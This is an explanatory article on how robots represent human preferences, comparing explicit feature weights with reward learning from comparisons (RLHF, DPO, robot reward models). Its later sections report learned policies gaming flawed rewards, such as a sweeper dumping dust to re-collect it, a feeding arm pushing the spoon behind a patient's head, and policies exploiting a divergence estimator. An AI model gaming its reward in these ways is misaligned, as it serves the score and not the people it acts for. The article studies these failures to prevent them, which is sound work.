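# Explicit human preferences in robot policies, compared with learning from feedback

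## What it means for a robot to represent a preference

In robotics, a preference is how a person wants a robot to do a task, beyond wanting the task done. Engineers can train a neural network until its behaviour fits the preference, or they can give the robot a statement of the preference that people can read and the software uses when the robot acts.

A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee to a person at a desk can take a short route over an open laptop or a longer one around it. The coffee arrives either way, but the person would strongly prefer the longer route because a spill on the laptop would be more expensive than one on the desk. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) simulated almost exactly this case in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. At first, their robot considered only the length of the trip, so it headed straight over the laptop. After a simulated person had pushed it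 off course four times, it planned the route around the laptop by itself.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one complete trip with the cup. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Today it is usually a neural network, and often a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. A *feature* is a named, measurable property of a situation or trajectory, such as the length of the trip or how much of it runs above the laptop. A *reward function* assigns numbers to situations or actions, with higher numbers meant for better ones. *Feedback* is any human signal about the robot's behaviour, such as a comparison of two trips, a rating, a push on the arm, a demonstration or a remark.

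Losey and colleagues' reward for a whole trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, and θ is the list of *preference weights*, which measure how much each feature matters to this person. Suppose route A is 1 metre long, with 0.3 metres of it above the laptop, and route B is 1.4 metres long and never above it. Each route loses one point per metre travelled and w points per metre above the laptop. Route A then scores −1 − 0.3w and route B scores −1.4, so B scores higher when w exceeds 4/3. The robot goes over the laptop when w is 0 and around it when w is 4, because A then scores −2.2.

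Engineers can write such a function by hand, but it has proved surprisingly hard to get right. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) repeats a standard cautionary example, in which a sweeping robot is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dust back on the floor and sweep it up again. Likewise, an engineer who rewards only short trips has chosen route A without meaning to. Rewards are even harder to write for manipulation because its tasks are long and have many parts, a difficulty that *SmoothVLA* (2026) lists among the obstacles to training robots by reward. Feedback avoids the need to write the function by hand, since someone who could never produce a formula for carrying coffee well can still watch two trips and pick the better one. But these judgements take time and money to collect, and feedback loses an advantage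 of handwritten functions, which is that anyone who reads one can see what it rewards, even if it is as bad as the dust reward.

### Where the preference can sit

Suppose a robot reliably takes route B. Something inside it must be responsible, and there are three main places to look.

A preference may be stored only in the policy's weights, which are the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and are separate from the few preference weights in θ. For example, an engineer can train the network to copy demonstrations of arms that steer around laptops. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *LIBERO-PeRM*. They wrote down 37 preferences about how a robot should reach a goal, such as keeping away from a certain object, then generated demonstrations that satisfied each one and trained policies on them. Current policies could learn the preferences through this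 training, but without it they struggled to follow them even when the prompt stated them. Another family of methods, which *SmoothVLA* also describes, adjusts the policy by directly contrasting better and worse trajectories, again without separately stating what makes one better.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses a similar case, Daniel Dennett's anecdote about a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description predicted the program's play very well, but nothing in the program's code or memory stated it. Cummins distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A rubber band executes a rule in the sense that it stretches when someone pulls it, but it can't reason from that rule or revise it. Similarly, a network that has only ever copied good trips may take route B by executing a rule it doesn't represent.

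In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first fit a *reward model*, usually another neural network, to people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They then train the policy to score well on it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how this became the usual recipe for language models, and points out that developers had seldom published the reward models or tested them rigorously. In the basic recipe, the reward model is no longer used once training ends. The policy then controls the arm, and it may not have fully learned to prefer B to A even if the reward model correctly rates B higher.

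The preference may instead be stored in an object that the robot's software uses when it acts. Losey and colleagues' robot stores its current estimate of θ, plans its route from it, and replans whenever the estimate changes. In *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a person types a preference, and a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) turns it into a logical formula about what must happen and in what order. Software compiles the formula into an automaton, in effect a chart of permitted steps, and merges it with a similar chart of the task, extracted earlier from demonstrations. The merged chart allows only plans that satisfy the preference. The network that produces the fine movements is unchanged. On average the robot followed the preference in 70.9% of simulated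 trials and 92.5% of trials on a real arm, so even a preference in this form is not always followed.

### Three tests of explicitness

An *explicit preference representation* is a part of the system that describes what a person wants and meets three tests: people can read it, the system computes its actions from it, and people can edit it to change the system's behaviour predictably.

The weights θ pass all three tests. An edit can be predictable even if it has no effect on what the robot does. For example, raising w from 0 to 1 leaves the robot on route A, which can be calculated with the arithmetic above before the robot is switched on.

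The first two tests have a counterpart in philosophy. *Explicitness with psychological ground* describes two views of explicitness, which Kirsh called the structural view and the process view. Roughly, on the structural view explicitness depends on the form in which a system holds information, and on the process view it depends on how the system gets to use that information. The essay argues for an intermediate position, in which explicitness comes in degrees. This position suits robots well, because most of the interesting ones pass one test and do badly on another.

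Some recent policies write out a plan in words before they move, but their movements may not follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that on tasks like those in training, the written plan was always right, and most failures came from movements that did not carry it out. For example, the plan may call for the soup while the gripper closes on the cream cheese. The movement network does receive the plan as an input, so the computation test needs care, because something can enter a computation without determining the result. To make the movements follow the plan more closely without retraining, their system samples several candidate movements, simulates the outcome of each, and has a separate vision-language model pick the one whose outcome best matches the plan. This beat earlier methods by up to 15% on tasks that recombine familiar skills.

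Earlier systems that Wu and colleagues mention show the opposite case. In these, a learned critic, a network that scores possible movements, chooses among candidates while the robot runs. The scores determine the action, but nobody can tell from them why one movement scored higher than another. The critic might favour carrying the coffee around the laptop because of the laptop or because of the colour of the desk.

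The written instruction, the most natural place for a person to put a preference, is weakest when it comes to editing, because changing it often doesn't change what the robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took simulated scenes with several objects in reach and changed the instruction to name a different one. Across four policies, the robot still went for the old object in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials, and for the new one in at most 13%. Two of the policies behaved much the same on real robots. The networks did encode the new instruction, since simple classifiers trained on their internal activity could recover the newly named object with high accuracy. Language could also affect behavior. In a set of tasks where the goal varies, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut one policy's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. The likely cause of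 the failures is training data in which a given scene nearly always goes with the same target, so a policy can choose the target from the scene alone.

Unlike those edits, which changed what the robot should do, "Take route B" specifies how to do it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction separately in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* They collected failed attempts and reran each with a correction added to the instruction, with the correction's content reversed, or with no advice and a new random seed. Across three general-purpose policies, 12.8% of the failures succeeded when rerun with the proper correction, 11.8% with the reversed one, and 28.2% with no advice. The similar results for proper and reversed corrections show that the policies were not using the advice. After policies were retrained on instructions describing each segment of a movement, the arm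 went in the direction the correction named in about 84% of episodes, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. Retraining therefore improved editability, but it did not reliably raise task success. None of the policies was reliable on a harder benchmark whose tasks include following a stated path around a transparent barrier, which is the closest published test to the coffee example.

The editing test also covers deleting the instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained policies with an empty instruction, and all six started moving in every episode. For two of them, changing the wording changed which task the robot carried out, but no wording determined whether it moved. A system can therefore pass the editing test for one kind of edit and fail it for another, so a readable sentence in the prompt is weak evidence that the robot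 represents the preference in the sense used here.

### Source and form

Where a preference comes from is separate from the form it takes inside the system. A person may state the preference, or the system may infer it from feedback, and both kinds exist in readable and unreadable forms. People who discuss this subject often confuse source with form, using "explicit" to mean hand-written and "learned" to mean unreadable.

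| | Explicit form | No explicit form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A person states it** | Pan and colleagues: a typed preference becomes an automaton that limits the robot's plans | Li and colleagues: designers choose a preference, and training on matching demonstrations puts it into the policy's weights |
| **The system learns it from feedback** | Losey and colleagues: pushes on the arm change named preference weights | RLHF, as Lambert and colleagues describe it: people's comparisons train a reward model, which trains the policy |

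From the same piece of feedback, "B was better than A", one system can raise a number labelled *laptop* and another can adjust a very large number of unlabelled parameters. Bobu describes the drawbacks of each approach. Someone has to supply the labelled features, and nobody can list in advance everything that people might care about. A network that finds its own features doesn't need such a list, but it is prone to rely on properties that merely happened to accompany the good examples.

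### How a choice becomes evidence

To learn from feedback in either form, a system needs a *human model*, that is, assumptions that connect what a person does to what the person wants. The most common one is *noisily rational choice*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The utility of a choice is the reward of the trajectory it leads to. To get each option's probability, the model multiplies its utility by β, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. β sets how closely choices track utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. When w is 4, route B's reward is 0.8 points higher than route A's. The probability of choosing B is then 50% at β = 0, 69% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 5.

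β also controls how much a robot should conclude from a single choice. Say it starts out evenly split between w = 0 (the laptop is irrelevant) and w = 4, and then sees the person choose B. By Bayes' rule the probability of w = 4 rises to about 63% if β is 1, and to about 89% if β is 5. A robot that overrates people's consistency will therefore read too much into a slip.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the formula covers many kinds of feedback. To apply it to a new kind, one has to specify which options the person was choosing among and which robot trajectory each option stands for. The options are the two trajectories shown in a comparison, or all the trajectories the person could have shown in a demonstration. Someone who presses the off switch is also choosing between two trajectories, preferring one where the robot stops here to one where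 it carries on.

The model is convenient but wrong in known ways. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from the best choice systematically, while the formula treats those departures as random. They also doubt that preferences are the right thing to represent. A more mechanical problem follows from a property they mention, that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. At β = 1, the person takes route A 31% of the time. If the robot considers ten slightly different ways around the laptop instead of one, the predicted share of route A falls to about 4%, even though nothing about the person has changed. Bobu's thesis proposes a replacement that accounts for how similar the options are, on the grounds that people facing an obstacle tend to think of going left or right, however many paths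 there are on each side.

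## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

When a person has only two trajectories to choose between, the noisily rational model shrinks to a short formula, and most methods for learning a reward from people rest on it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure that later work still follows. It uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run side by side:

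1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. Software picks pairs of short clips from these attempts and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The improved policy then produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. The system ignored the pairs they declined to compare.

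### The Bradley–Terry loss

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the clip's score r is the sum of those numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction about the person's choice:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is noisily rational choice with two options and β fixed at 1. Fixing β doesn't restrict the model, because the network can represent a more consistent person by spreading its scores further apart. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

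Suppose the reward model scores route B at 2 and route A at 1. It predicts that the person will prefer B with probability 0.731. Training adjusts the model to minimize the loss, which for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the person picks A, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.313.

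Either answer moves the scores. When the person picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's, even though the model already had them in the right order, because 0.731 is still short of 1. When the person picks A, training lowers B's score and raises A's, and it pushes harder. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has size 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so the surprising answer counts for nearly three times as much. With a step size of 0.1, a choice of A would take B from 2 to 1.927 and A from 1 to 1.073, and the predicted preference for B would fall to 0.701. (Real training adjusts the network's weights rather than the scores themselves, so the scores of similar trips shift too. That is how a few hundred answers can affect trips that nobody has judged.)

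If people pick B in 80% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is ln 4, about 1.39, because the prediction then matches the frequency. If they pick B every time, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the scores keep drifting apart. Christiano and colleagues limited this by penalising large network weights, and they also assumed that one answer in ten is a random guess. Under that assumption, the prediction for scores of 2 and 1 drops to 0.708, and no prediction can exceed 0.95, so one contractor's mistake can't dominate the training.

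The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the answers as well as 2 and 1. This is why the researchers rescaled the rewards before passing them to the policy. A score of 2 means only that the model predicts that people will prefer that trip to one that scores 1, not that the trip is good or even acceptable.

### Backflips, Atari and driving

Researchers had been learning rewards from comparisons for years before 2017, but mostly in small problems and with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with deep networks and applied the method to Atari video games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

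| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to policies trained on the task's true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: better than the true reward on one game, no progress past the first level on another |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
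| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Learned, though changes of background confused it |

The robot tasks and the games come with a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to check the result. The last three behaviours have no such score, so the researchers could check them only by watching the videos. They also gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves. Feedback for the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time. Roughly five hours of comparisons for a game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

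In one case, a four-legged robot learned more from human answers than from answers generated from the true score. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The task's reward already included a handwritten bonus for staying upright, but the human judgements were more useful.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. The early clips had shown only unskilled play, so the reward model had learned only part of what makes a good game. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addresses a related problem. A policy that starts out moving at random produces clips that differ very little, so a person can't convey much by comparing them. The paper's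 method starts with demonstrations and then uses comparisons to improve on them.

Since each answer takes a person's time, the software's choice of pairs also matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. This crude rule did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) focused on how to choose the questions. Its system generated its own pairs of trajectories and picked each pair to rule out as much as possible of the space of reward functions that might still be right.

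In the coffee example, suppose the robot knows only that w, the penalty per metre above the laptop, lies between 0 and 4. Asking about routes A and B splits this range at 4/3, so "B" rules out a third of the range and "A" rules out two thirds. If the robot instead compares A with a detour 1.6 metres long, the split falls at w = 2, and either answer rules out half. Ten perfect answers to questions that halve the range would narrow it to a width of about 0.004. People make mistakes, so a practical system makes the disfavoured values less probable instead of ruling them out. Sadigh and colleagues derived a bound on the number of questions needed to converge. In simulated driving, their method converged faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate them. They then ran a study with real users.

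A question that splits the range evenly can still be a bad one if the person finds the two trips almost equally good and answers more or less at random. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes a criterion called information gain that accounts for this. It is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's weights. When the person would answer nearly at random, both uncertainties are high, so the information gain is low. Choosing questions by information gain was about ten times as data-efficient as using earlier criteria, including the one Sadigh and colleagues used, and it gave the robot a rule for when to stop asking.

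### Leaving out the reward model

The pipeline builds a reward model only to train a policy on it, which suggests a shortcut. Engineers usually keep the policy close to a reference policy, such as the one it started from, by subtracting a penalty for straying. That arrangement has an exact solution. The best policy takes each option with a probability proportional to

π_ref(option) × exp(reward / λ)

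where π_ref is the reference policy's probability for the option and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

reward = λ × ln(π(option) / π_ref(option)) + constant

The constant is the same for both options, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting loss uses the policy's probabilities in place of the reward model's scores, so engineers can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

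Suppose the reference policy takes route A 80% of the time and route B 20%. If B's reward is one point higher than A's, as in the worked example, the corresponding policy takes B about 40% of the time when λ is 1 and more than 99.9% of the time when λ is 0.1. The comparisons alone don't determine how far the behaviour should move, so someone has to choose λ.

Contrastive preference learning extends the idea to long sequences of movements. It assumes that people judge a clip by how close each action came to the best one available, rather than by its total reward. Under that assumption, a clip's score is a constant times the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the clip. Training therefore needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

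These methods are simpler, but they leave engineers without a separate reward model to examine. With one, engineers can see how it scores a trip over the laptop before they train any policy on that score. They can also test it on comparisons held back from training. If the robot misbehaves, they can find out whether the reward model was wrong or the policy failed to follow it. DPO rules out that last check. Anyone can compute an implied reward from the policy's probabilities, but that reward matches the policy by construction, so it can't be used to check whether the policy went wrong. Engineers lose a way of testing, but they don't lose an explicit representation of preferences, because nobody could read the reward model's criteria in the first place.

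DPO is hard to apply to many current robot policies because they generate movements by flow matching, a process that turns random noise into a smooth motion step by step. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that the probability of a particular movement is not readily available from such policies, and DPO needs those probabilities to calculate its loss. They do, however, mention earlier work that applied DPO to robot pick-and-place skills using human preferences.

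*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gets comparisons from moments when a person takes over the controls, rather than from questions. The policy proposes an action, and a model predicts where that action would lead over the next several steps and draws the path on a screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over. The system records that the person's action is better than the policy's, both in the present situation and in the next few predicted ones, so a single takeover yields several comparisons. Training combines plain imitation of the person's actions with a preference loss much like DPO's, but without the reference policy.

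This assumes that a correction also suits later steps, which becomes less likely the further ahead those steps are. A push to the left may be right when the cup is 20 centimetres from the laptop but far too late, or too weak, at 5 centimetres. If the system applies the correction to too few future steps, it misses the dangerous situations, and if it applies it to too many, it learns preferences that the person doesn't have. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both errors. In tests on simulated driving and robot arms, with human and artificial experts, their method learned considerably faster than an earlier one based on takeovers. Bıyık similarly criticises systems that treat every intervention as the same fixed penalty, because they discard what the person did to correct the robot.

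### Robot reward models in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work in robotics aims to build a reward model that can evaluate any task from a video and a written instruction, without new feedback for each task. These models usually start from a vision-language model. They belong to the same family as the reward models above, but they rely less on human preferences than one might expect.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models to score each attempt from 1 to 5, where 1 means no progress on the instructed task and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or changing their instructions. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf. These methods produced most of the 45,072 training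 examples. Others came from a collection of robot attempts scored by human evaluators. People checked every example in the test set. The smaller model's scores were off by 0.845 points on average when its training included the created failures, and by 1.45 points when it didn't.

They then used the larger model's scores as the reward for training a real robot arm, and compared this with a person marking each attempt as a success or a failure:

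| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward* model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the ten-point gap on the drawer is a difference of two trials and could easily be luck. The 25-point gap on the monkey is better evidence that the person was still the better judge.

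*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) returned to pairwise comparisons on a much larger scale. Its dataset holds over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from videos of people. The model learns to predict how far along a successful attempt is at each frame, and which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. When it was trained on progress labels alone, its ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts in new settings agreed only weakly with the true order, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. When the model provided the reward for a real robot arm, the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while a policy trained with a *RoboReward* model reached 55%. The *RoboReward* model often gave its highest scores for picking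 up the wrong object, so the robot learned to do that.

Software generated these comparisons without any further human labelling. It ranks an expert demonstration above a failed attempt, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above the same video with part of it run backwards. These rules don't rank routes A and B. Both trips deliver the coffee, so as expert demonstrations both would count as complete, and the rule for comparing attempts at the same task pairs only those that differ in outcome or progress. The model also sees eight frames of each video regardless of its length, so that it doesn't treat longer videos as better or worse, and this hides much of the difference between a hurried trip and a careful one. In *Robometer*, "preference" therefore means a training signal about task success, not a person's preference for how the coffee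 is delivered. The bibliography of *Large Reward Models* (2026), another attempt at general rewards, lists more models of this kind up to August 2026.

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence trained their policy, π∗0.6, on attempts that people label as successes or failures, without any pairwise comparisons. Each time step subtracts one point from the reward, a success ends the attempt with no further deduction, and a failure incurs a large penalty. A second network learns to predict the outcome from any moment, in effect the number of steps left until success. If the attempt goes sufficiently better after an action than this network predicted, the system tags the action as good, and otherwise as bad. The policy trains on all the actions and their tags, and when engineers deploy the robot, they set the tag to good. Experts can also take over during an attempt, and the system tags everything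 they do as good.

Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. In one trial of the method, the researchers also cared how the task was done, and counted an attempt as a success only if the T-shirt was folded with its collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

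A success label can therefore express a preference, but only if somebody thinks of it first. Suppose the route over a laptop takes 100 time steps and the route around it takes 140. If the labeller marks both as successes, the route over the laptop scores about 40 points higher, and training favours it. The robot learns to go around only if the labeller counts trips over the laptop as failures. By October 2026, Physical Intelligence had begun to let other developers fine-tune its latest models on data they upload (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), so more of these decisions will fall to people who have a particular kitchen or factory in mind.

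### Why judge instead of specify

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot perform or write as a formula. Sadigh and colleagues note that it is difficult to demonstrate aggressive driving or the movement of a robot arm with many joints, and that people struggle even to say how much numerical reward a movement should get. The backflip is probably the clearest case. Nobody had a reward function for it, and no human could demonstrate it in a one-legged robot's body, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

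The other great advantage, which Bobu describes, is that a neural network needs no agreed list of features. If it works from camera images, its input includes the laptop from the beginning. Enough comparisons could in principle teach it to keep liquids away from electronics, or from sleeping cats, even if nobody had named either as a concern.

This freedom requires more data. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues write in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that some methods of learning rewards from demonstrations require a rigid form, such as a weighted sum of preset features, while looser methods need enormous amounts of data. Comparisons make this need harder to meet, because the answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information. Bıyık concedes that comparisons may take many more rounds of interaction than demonstrations. Some of his group's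 remedies get more information from each round, for example by letting people say how strongly they prefer a trip, asking about one attribute at a time, or accepting a spoken correction. Learning from spoken corrections took little more than half as long as learning from comparisons, since the person had to watch only one trip.

Another way to reduce the data needed is to keep learning from people's judgements but replace the neural reward model with a short list of weights on features that the designers define. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people assemble pizzas with a robot and press buttons to approve or disapprove of its actions. The system treats an approved action as chosen over everything else the robot could have done at that moment. It also treats the person's own steps in making the pizza as choices, and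 fits the weights to both sources with the same exponential formula as above. In simulation, using both sources together gave better estimates of people's preferences, and the results with real users were in the same direction.

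## How rewards learned from feedback go wrong

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still train a robot to do something those people would hate. This can happen even when every answer in the training data is correct. It becomes more likely when the people giving feedback can't see everything the robot did, or when the software misinterprets their answers. A policy can also learn the wrong behavior even if the reward is correct.

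### Fitting the answers for the wrong reason

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) calls the basic failure *reward misidentification*. The reward model does well on comparisons it wasn't trained on, but a policy that maximises its scores does poorly on the reward people actually intend. The researchers studied this in simulated tasks with a known true reward. In one, a robot arm feeds a patient from a spoon. They mixed varying amounts of random movement into an expert policy, producing 324 attempts of very different quality. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs according to the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. Then they fitted a reward model to the labels and used that model to train a policy.

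| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touching a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked. In each task, the policy trained on the reward model scored higher under that model than the policy trained on the true reward did. For feeding, the scores were 277 and 124. The policy trained on the reward model had learned behaviour that the model overrated.

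In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. This reward keeps rising after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

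The coffee robot could fail in the same way. Suppose that in every training trip that avoided the laptop, the robot also kept to the left. One possible reward model subtracts 1.2 points for a trip over the laptop. Another ignores the laptop and adds 1.2 points for keeping left. Both put the left-hand trip 1.2 points ahead, so both predict with probability 0.77 that people will prefer it, and both have a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.263 when people do. More comparisons from the same desk can't distinguish the models, and neither can held-out comparisons, because the held-out trips contain the same coincidence. If somebody moves the laptop to the left side of the desk, the first model penalizes a left-hand trip over it, while the second still rewards that trip.

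In the experiments, more data of the same kind raised the success rate at feeding from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but success at scratching never got above 1.3%.

Some failures came from inputs that were irrelevant to the task. The target-touching arm learned to fold up and spin because fast-moving joints happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the data. Its performance improved greatly when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs. This remedy requires someone who knows which inputs are irrelevant, and it didn't help with feeding, where the reward model misused an input that the true reward does depend on. Feeding got worse when the researchers removed a relevant input, information about the food, from the reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell to 4%.

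These reward models took named, measurable quantities as inputs, but the rewards still weren't explicit, because nobody could read off how the network combined those inputs. To explain the spinning, the researchers had to calculate how much each input raised or lowered the score at each moment of an attempt. For the scratching task, they eventually added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The network already had the information it needed to work this out but hadn't done so, and performance improved greatly once the input was added.

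### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison records which trajectory a person preferred, but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds the reason. In its simulated tests, a robot arm faces two cubes and has to handle the larger one, and each training comparison comes with a sentence saying that the preferred cube is larger. In the picking task, the larger cube is always red during training, so a reward model can get every training answer right from the colour alone. The test then swaps the colours.

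A language model turns this sentence into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. The software splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, and the score splits in the same way. Training pushes the first part of the score to predict the person's choice on its own. In the version that did best on these tasks, training also pushes the second part to be equal for both trajectories, so that colour can't determine which one scores higher.

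With the colours swapped, an ordinary reward model ranked 54% of the pairs correctly on the picking task, and the new method ranked 82%. When the models worked from camera images, the ordinary one fell to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour. The new method reached 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after training on four. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, and without images, it still ranked 78% correctly. On a pulling task, however, the new method scored 86%, while a model trained on the same four tasks without reasons scored 91%.

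The method depends on variety in the data. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, and the same sentence described both. If it had been red every time, nothing in the training objective would have prevented the network from using the direction for "larger" to represent redness. So telling the coffee robot "I preferred that trip because it stayed away from the laptop" would help most if the robot also trained with the laptop in a different place.

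Hwang and colleagues generated the choices and the reasons with software. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected both from people in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, using 350 pairs of simulated drives by an off-road robot and tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". Adding the learned human reward to the task's own reward raised the share of successful runs from 67.5% to 77.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate what the reasons contributed, so it is evidence for human feedback in general.

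### When the score keeps rising

The damage a flawed reward model does depends on how hard training pushes the policy towards high scores. If the coffee robot's reward model has learned "the further left, the better", a little training helps, because the robot swings left and clears the laptop. More training keeps raising the learned score by making the robot swing further left, until the cup is travelling along the edge of the desk.

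Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Measuring it with real people would take a great many judgements, so the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. The researchers trained other reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then optimised language models against those reward models while tracking the gold-standard score.

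As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sums up the result, the gold-standard score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. KL divergence measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that of the policy it started as. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the score peaks when d is about 2.7 and is back where it began when d is about 7.4. Any further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

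DPO and similar methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the judgements of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as the measure of true quality, and found that the same formula fitted well. The policies tended to rely on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. It's also unclear how far extra feedback would delay the decline. The 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, yielded no explicit rule for its effect.

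The standard precaution is to penalize the policy for straying from a reference policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The penalty is less dependable for robots. When Tien and colleagues added one for leaving the range of behaviour in the training data, their robot did even worse. They had used another trained network to estimate how far the policy strayed, and the policy exploited that network's errors as well.

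A better fix is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour, as the 2017 procedure does. Casper and colleagues point out that the timing is difficult. If new comparisons arrive too rarely, the policy starts behaving in ways that the reward model scores unreliably, and if they arrive too often, the judges waste much of their effort. They suggest detecting problems by monitoring disagreement among several reward models, as well as the divergence.

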